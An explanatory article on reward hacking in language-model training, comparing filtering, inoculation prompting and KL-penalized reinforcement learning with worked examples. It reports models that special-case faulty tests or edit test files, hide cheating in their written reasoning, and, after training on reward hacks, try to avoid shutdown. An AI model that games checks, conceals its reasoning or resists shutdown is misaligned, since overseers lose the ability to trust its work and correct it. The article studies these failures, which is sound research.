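Kei Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had already found similar transfer in 2024, when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo by expert iteration on tasks where exploits earned high scores. The model became 2.6 times as likely to use exploits on tasks it had not been trained on. This suggested that repeated filtering can teach a general tendency to exploit scores.

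Mia Taylor and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on even harmless exploits can have wider effects. Their dataset, *School of Reward Hacks*, contains about a thousand examples of gaming simple tasks, such as filling a text with the keywords that a grader counts. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and tried to avoid being shut down in invented scenarios. However, most of the demonstrations were deliberate exploits, so this result is weak evidence about datasets in which only 1 percent are exploits. Countdown-Code used a proportion closer to ordinary practice, but it measured only cheating on code.

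### When every outcome is clean

A 2025 experiment with GPT-4o-mini suggests that removing every exploit may not be enough. The researchers used programming problems that came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by including a special case for the wrong one. They created the training data in four steps:

1. Have the model write ten solutions to each problem, with an instruction to pass the tests even if this requires special cases. Under this instruction, 28 percent of its solutions were exploits.
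2. Have another language model identify the exploits, and keep one honest solution per problem.
3. Look for missed exploits by hand. The researchers found and removed two or three, which left 146 solutions.
4. Train GPT-4o-mini to imitate these solutions, including the reasoning it wrote before each answer, but without the instruction to pass the tests at any cost.

After training, the model used exploits significantly more often on new problems of the same kind, even though every solution in its training data was honest. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same solutions made exploits less common.

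The unwanted behavior probably comes from the reasoning in the filtered data. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly listed 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning described the error and a possible special case to get around it, but its program was correct. A filter that checks only the program keeps this example, and training then makes such reasoning more common.

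The limit on the density ratio shows what the filter missed. For any honest attempt *x* at a problem,

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(x)}{\pi_0(x\mid\text{neutral})}=\frac{1}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{instruction})}\cdot\frac{\pi_0(x\mid\text{instruction})}{\pi_0(x\mid\text{neutral})}$$

where "neutral" means the prompt without the instruction. The first factor comes from filtering. If 28 percent of attempts at the problem are exploits, it is only 1/0.72, or about 1.4. The second comes from removing the instruction and has no fixed limit. Filtering keeps the data close to the policy that generated them, which may be far from the policy that trains on them.

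Suppose a model considers an exploit in 2 percent of its attempts and goes through with it half the time, so 1 percent of its solutions are exploits. Training raises the rate of considering exploits to 32 percent and, because every outcome in the training data is honest, lowers the rate of going through with them to 20 percent. Exploits then make up 6.4 percent of its solutions. A model that already considered exploits in 80 percent of its attempts would improve, with exploits falling from 40 percent of its solutions to 16 percent or less.

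These figures are invented, but the researchers saw both patterns when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o used exploits more often after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had used them often before this training, did so less. Every model used more exploits when trained without the instruction than with it.

In an online discussion of the experiment, readers disagreed about how surprising this was. Some thought the reasoning revealed the trait. About half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. But the researchers judged seven of ten randomly chosen texts innocent, one borderline and two suspicious. One reader suspected that the filter was responsible, because dropping the problems on which the model usually cheats would leave those on which it talks about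 cheating without doing it. The researchers replied that with ten attempts per problem they could often find an honest solution even to problems that invited exploits. They agreed that training on the programs without the reasoning would be a valuable test, but they had not done it.

The experiment used only 146 examples of one kind of task. It shows that honest outcomes don't guarantee honest behavior, but not how often the problem arises in practice. The researchers think this is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests today.

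A trait can also spread through data in which no reader would notice it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that were plain number sequences and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. They call this *subliminal learning*. The trait generally did not spread when the two models started from different base models, presumably because the signal lies in patterns that only closely related models share.

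This limit gives little protection in repeated filtering, where a model usually trains on its own attempts. It also helps interpret the GPT-4o-mini experiment. The effect appeared in other models too, so the readable content of the reasoning probably explains at least part of it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where subliminal learning may have added to it.

### Can better filters or different prompts help?

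The simplest precaution is to read a sample of the data. If 1.2 percent of solutions are exploits, someone who checks 100 at random has a 30 percent chance of finding none. Checking 400 reduces that chance to less than 1 percent. Even if the sample reveals the problem, developers still have to find the exploits outside it.

Khalifa and colleagues checked every solution against the true reward and removed all the exploits before training Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles without cheating, more than under any other remedy they tried. This is the strongest evidence that the exploits in the data caused the later cheating. It also shows that a good filter can work, but few tasks have answers as easy to check as arithmetic. A filter that caught 90 percent of the exploits would have left about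 19, and the experiment doesn't show whether so few would still be harmful.

Where no exact check exists, developers may be able to detect tampering instead. In Countdown-Code, every exploit changes something in the files that an honest solution leaves alone, so an automatic comparison can find it. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for such attempts during reinforcement learning, which kept cheating below 20 percent while the model still improved at the puzzles. With larger penalties, cheating on HumanEval also fell, from 38 to 15 percent. Telling the model not to change the test worked less well. With a mild instruction, the model solved only about 40 percent of the puzzles honestly, and with a strict one it solved none honestly.

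Another remedy is to request the unwanted behavior during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added such requests to the training prompts and left them out afterward. In four settings, models learned less of the unwanted behavior this way, with little loss of the skills the training was meant to teach. Requests that produced more of the behavior before training were also better at keeping models from learning it.

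The logarithmic loss may explain this. If a model would cheat with a probability of 1 percent under a neutral prompt, the loss on an exploit in the training data is 4.6, and training has to change the model a lot to reduce it. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 90 percent, the loss is only 0.11 and the model has little left to learn. The GPT-4o-mini experiment did the reverse by generating data under a prompt that encouraged exploits and removing that prompt before training, so the model had to learn the tendency that the prompt had supplied.

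When Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation, their models cheated nearly 100 percent of the time when asked to and almost never otherwise. They take this as a sign that the models had not deeply absorbed the behavior. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant reduced this effect in standard tests, but the bad behavior returned under several other prompts, including a harmless one. Inoculation may therefore limit a behavior to certain prompts instead of preventing the model from learning it, and a developer who tests only the usual prompt would miss it.

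Developers could filter on reasoning as well as outcomes. For the GPT-4o-mini experiment, there are only forecasts of how much this would help. One reader gave an 80 percent chance that removing the solutions whose reasoning mentioned passing the tests would at least halve the effect in other models. One of the researchers expected that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 percent in the other models. The smaller figure for GPT-4o-mini fits the suspicion that part of its effect was subliminal, since no filter on readable text would remove that part.

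If such a filter is used repeatedly, exploits with innocent-looking reasoning could also spread from round to round, like the bookkeeper's fraud, if they pass more often than honest attempts do. Khalifa and colleagues describe an earlier study that found something similar in reinforcement learning. A model at first cheated openly on coding tasks. Under stronger optimization pressure, it kept cheating at a high rate, but its written reasoning no longer made this plain.

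## Is selection gentler than reinforcement learning on the same score?

Developers with a flawed score can use it to filter an imitator's attempts, or train the imitator by reinforcement learning to raise the score. Many people who write about AI safety expect filtering to do less harm. Buck Shlegeris doubted this in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to raise the score of a reward model based on people's judgments. Shlegeris thought RLHF was no worse than generating 100 outputs and having another model pick the best. He had not heard a convincing argument that it was worse, but commenters on his post offered several.

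### The case for filtering

A commenter who goes by davidad argued in four steps:

1. People's feedback has systematic errors. For example, they approve of an impressive invented answer more readily than of "I don't know".
2. In human writing, looking well reasoned tends to go with being coherent and consistent with other information. A model that imitates the writing preserves some of this correlation.
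3. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wins approval, which can break the correlation.
4. Filtering only picks from what the imitator already writes, so the outputs that pass are more likely to have the qualities people thought they were selecting for.

Sam Marks, together with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, constructed an example. A model has three components: A makes an output both true and persuasive, B makes it only true, and C makes it only persuasive. The model gives them shares *w* that add up to 1. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the components' random strengths in one output, then

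$$\text{truth}=w_A a+w_B b,\qquad \text{persuasiveness}=w_A a+w_C c$$

Suppose the shares are equal, the average strengths are 2, 2 and 3, and each strength has a standard deviation of 1. The average output then scores 1.67 on persuasiveness and 1.33 on truth. About one output in 430 reaches a persuasiveness of 3, and outputs at that level average 2 on truth. If reinforcement learning can only adjust the shares, it raises C's share to 100%. Persuasiveness then also averages 3, but truth falls to zero.

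The same example can favor reinforcement learning. If A had an average strength of 3 and C had 2, reinforcement learning would put all the probability on A, and truth would average 3. Filtering for the same persuasiveness would give an average of 2.33. Marks doubted that the example explains the failures people see in practice, because those failures also occur with best-of-*n*, which works well in the example.

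### Does equal selection bring equal trouble?

Erik Jenner objected that strong enough filtering also destroys correlations. He suspected that filtering seems safer because people almost never filter hard enough to match the scores reinforcement learning reaches. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), likewise warns that picking the top-scoring response can worsen reward hacking if the reward model is flawed.

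But Jenner also thought that two methods could reach the same score with different results. Suppose the score *X* and the true value *Y* are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 1,000 attempts has an average *X* of 3.24 and an average *Y* of 1.62, half as much. A change to the model's parameters could reach the same average score by raising *X* by 3.24 in every attempt, without changing *Y*.

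In his answer to davidad, Shlegeris argued that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would end up reweighting the model's original answers in favor of those the overseer likes. As far as he could tell, this would not generally break more correlations than best-of-*n* does.

### Why a KL penalty turns training into reweighting

Without a penalty, the best policy under the score always produces the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this happens even if the score is perfect, so a language model would lose all its variety. With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes

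$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where *r*(*x*) is the score of attempt *x*. The solution is

$$\pi^{*}(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take the logarithm of the second formula and solve it for the score:

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$$

Substituting this into the first formula cancels the terms that contain π₀ and leaves

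$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole attempts.

The optimal policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is therefore a reweighted version of the base policy. In Jenner's example, weighting attempts by *e*^(*X*/β) raises *Y* by half a point for every point it adds to *X*. At an average *X* of 3.24, *Y* averages 1.62, as it does under best-of-1,000. This policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 5.3 nats. Raising *X* by the same amount without raising *Y* would take 7.0 nats, so the penalty is smaller if the correlation is kept.

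Other methods can reach the same policy. A return-conditioned model does so under exponential weighting if the returns are first divided by β. It then requests each return *R* with probability proportional to *P*(*R*)*e*^(*R*/β), where *P*(*R*) is the return's frequency in the recordings. If the model fits the recordings exactly and outcomes don't depend on chance, an attempt *x* that earns *R* has probability

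$$\frac{P(R)\,e^{R/\beta}}{Z}\cdot\frac{\pi_0(x)}{P(R)}=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{R/\beta}}{Z}$$

This is π* again, so exponential weighting has the same result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, even though it sounds like a form of imitation.

Filtering can also approach π* as the number of attempts grows, if it uses *soft best-of-n*, which picks one attempt at random with weights that rise exponentially with the score. Khattar and colleagues tried this on their robot arm with 75 candidates. Moderate settings did about 8 to 9 percentage points better than no selection, while very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of forecasting error.

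### When the proof does not apply

The proof describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Paul Christiano noted that the model in Marks's example can't represent π*, since it can only change the shares of three fixed components. He argued that, with a KL penalty, reinforcement learning and conditioning can differ only if the model is limited in this way. Marks was not reassured, because he didn't expect a real network to approximate such an unusual distribution well.

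Davidad worried that training would settle on one kind of answer before the penalty had much effect. Another commenter, LawrenceC, replied that developers could then increase the penalty. That would work, but a larger penalty also lowers the score somewhat.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common training algorithms also only approximate the objective in the proof. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues recommend distinguishing between choosing a bad target policy and failing to approximate a good one. Davidad's third step could describe either failure, but the proof answers it only for the first.

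### One problem under every method

A small example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose the base policy makes three kinds of attempt:

- *Ordinary* attempts, 90 percent of the total, have a score of 5 and a true value of 5.
- *Skilled* attempts, 9.9 percent, have a score of 8 and a true value of 8.
- *Exploits*, 0.1 percent, have a score of 10 and a true value of −100.

| Method | Ordinary | Skilled | Exploits | Mean score | Mean true value |
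|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 5.3 | 5.19 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0001% | 5.0 | 5.04 |
| Best of 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 7.0 | 5.88 |
| Best of 100 | 0.003% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 8.2 | −2.28 |
| Conditioning on a score of at least 8 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 8.0 | 6.92 |
| Conditioning on a score of 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | −100 |
| Ten rounds of score-weighted imitation | 7.0% | 85.0% | 8.0% | 7.9 | −0.84 |
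| Reinforcement learning, KL penalty with β = 1.11 | 36.5% | 59.9% | 3.7% | 7.0 | 2.95 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | −100 |

Lowering the temperature nearly eliminates the exploits, but it also removes most of the skilled attempts, so the true value falls slightly. This result assumes that each kind of attempt is a single action. If ordinary attempts instead took 100 equally common forms and skilled attempts only one, the skilled form would be the most common, and the same temperature would raise the true value to 6.64.

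With best-of-*n* selection at *n* = 10, an ordinary attempt is chosen only if all ten draws are ordinary, which happens 35 percent of the time. An exploit is chosen whenever one appears, which happens in 1 percent of sets of 10 and 9.5 percent of sets of 100. In this problem, 10 is the best choice of *n*, and from *n* = 25 on, selection is worse than plain imitation.

Conditioning on a score of at least 8 keeps the top 10 percent of attempts, and one in 100 of those is an exploit. Best-of-10 has the same exploit rate, but conditioning leaves no ordinary attempts, so its true value is higher. Only exploits score 10, so conditioning on a score of 10 produces only exploits.

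**Score-weighted imitation** trains a new policy each round on the current policy's attempts, weighting each attempt by its score *s*. After ten rounds, an attempt's weight is its original probability times *s*¹⁰. The true value peaks at 5.29 after two rounds and falls below that of plain imitation after four, while the mean score keeps rising. Since *s*¹⁰ equals *e*^(10 log *s*), the policy after ten rounds is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with log *s* as its reward and a β of 0.1.

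Reinforcement learning without a penalty produces a policy that always exploits the score. With a penalty, the policy still exploits it sometimes, whatever the value of β. The best β, about 4.5, gives a true value of only 5.24.

### Equal scores can hide unequal harm

Best-of-10 and the KL-penalized policy have nearly the same mean score, about 7.0, and nearly the same KL divergence, about 0.9 nats, but the KL-penalized policy produces almost four times as many exploits. Filtering is therefore the gentler method here, whether they are matched on score or on KL divergence.

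This result reverses if exploits score 8.01 instead of 10. Best-of-10 uses only the order of the scores, so its policy stays the same, with a true value of 5.88. The KL-penalized policy weights attempts exponentially by score, so an exploit now gets almost the same weight as a skilled attempt. With β adjusted to match the mean score of best-of-10, this policy produces exploits only 0.7 percent of the time and has a true value of 6.24. This supports Shlegeris's later point in the discussion that which method does more damage at a given score depends on how the score and the true value vary together.

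LawrenceC gave a more extreme example in favor of filtering. A million normal sentences have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one bad sentence has a score of 100,000. If we keep only sentences that score above 99, about 10,000 normal ones remain, so the bad one comes up about once in 10,000 draws. A KL penalty would need a β of about 22,000 to keep the bad sentence that rare, and would then raise the average score of the normal sentences by only 0.04 points. Kwa and colleagues analyze this kind of failure, in which huge errors in the score defeat a KL penalty. Capping all scores at 100 fixes it. With a β of 1, the bad sentence then appears about once in 10,000 draws, and the normal ones average 99.

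*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a calculation over five possible outputs. When the score overrates two rare, poor outputs, both best-of-*n* and exponential weighting first raise the true value from 0.31 to almost 0.7. With more selection, the true value approaches 0.1 under best-of-*n* and falls to 0.40 under exponential weighting by the end of the range tested. When the score instead overrates a worthless output that the base policy already produces half the time, both methods do worse than the base policy from the start, so staying close to the base policy gives little protection against an error that is already common.

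Experiments have not settled the dispute. Shlegeris pointed out that in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score and the gold score had a similar relationship under both methods. Davidad answered that he was worried about a different gap, between a person's quick approval and the verdict of a research group with unlimited time to think. The experiment could not measure that gap because its gold model represented the quick approval.

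### Why reward extrapolation has no row

Every row in the table uses the given score, but reward extrapolation learns its own reward from ranked attempts. If the ranking contains only ordinary and skilled attempts, the learned reward will put skilled ones higher, but the ranking doesn't constrain its value for exploits. If the learned reward puts exploits below skilled attempts, reinforcement learning will produce only skilled ones, for a true value of 8, the best outcome in this problem. If it puts exploits on top, the true value will be −100, the worst outcome.

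T-REX used twelve attempts for most of its Atari games. A set of that size would include an exploit only 1.2 percent of the time, and the result would then depend on whether the person ranking the attempts recognized it. The policy might also find a fourth kind of behavior that the base policy almost never produces, and the problem does not define its value.

### What the method determines, and what the amount does

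The methods differ in how much more common they can make a rare action. Best-of-*n* can make it at most *n* times as common, and conditioning on a threshold can make it at most 1/*p* times as common, where *p* is the share of attempts that pass. Both limits hold however badly the score misjudges an attempt. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β has a limit of *e*^(*R*/β), where *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. For scores from 5 to 10 and a β of 1.11, exploits could become at most 90 times as common, and they became 37 times as common. This limit disappears if scores have no upper bound or if there is no penalty.

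How much harm a method does within its limit depends on how strongly it selects. Going from the best of 10 to the best of 100 turned a modest gain into a loss, and so did going from two rounds of weighted imitation to ten. How much selection is too much also depends on how harmful the exploits are. If they were merely worthless, with a true value of 0, the best of 100 would average 7.24 and the best of 10 would average 6.87.

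Filtering is usually gentler in practice because strong filtering takes so many draws. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences more than 30 nats from the base policy. Best-of-*n* would need about 10 trillion draws to apply that much selection, and he thought it was unclear whether the result would be safe even then. Repeated training on filtered attempts removes this practical limit, because each round starts from a policy that already contains the selection from earlier rounds.
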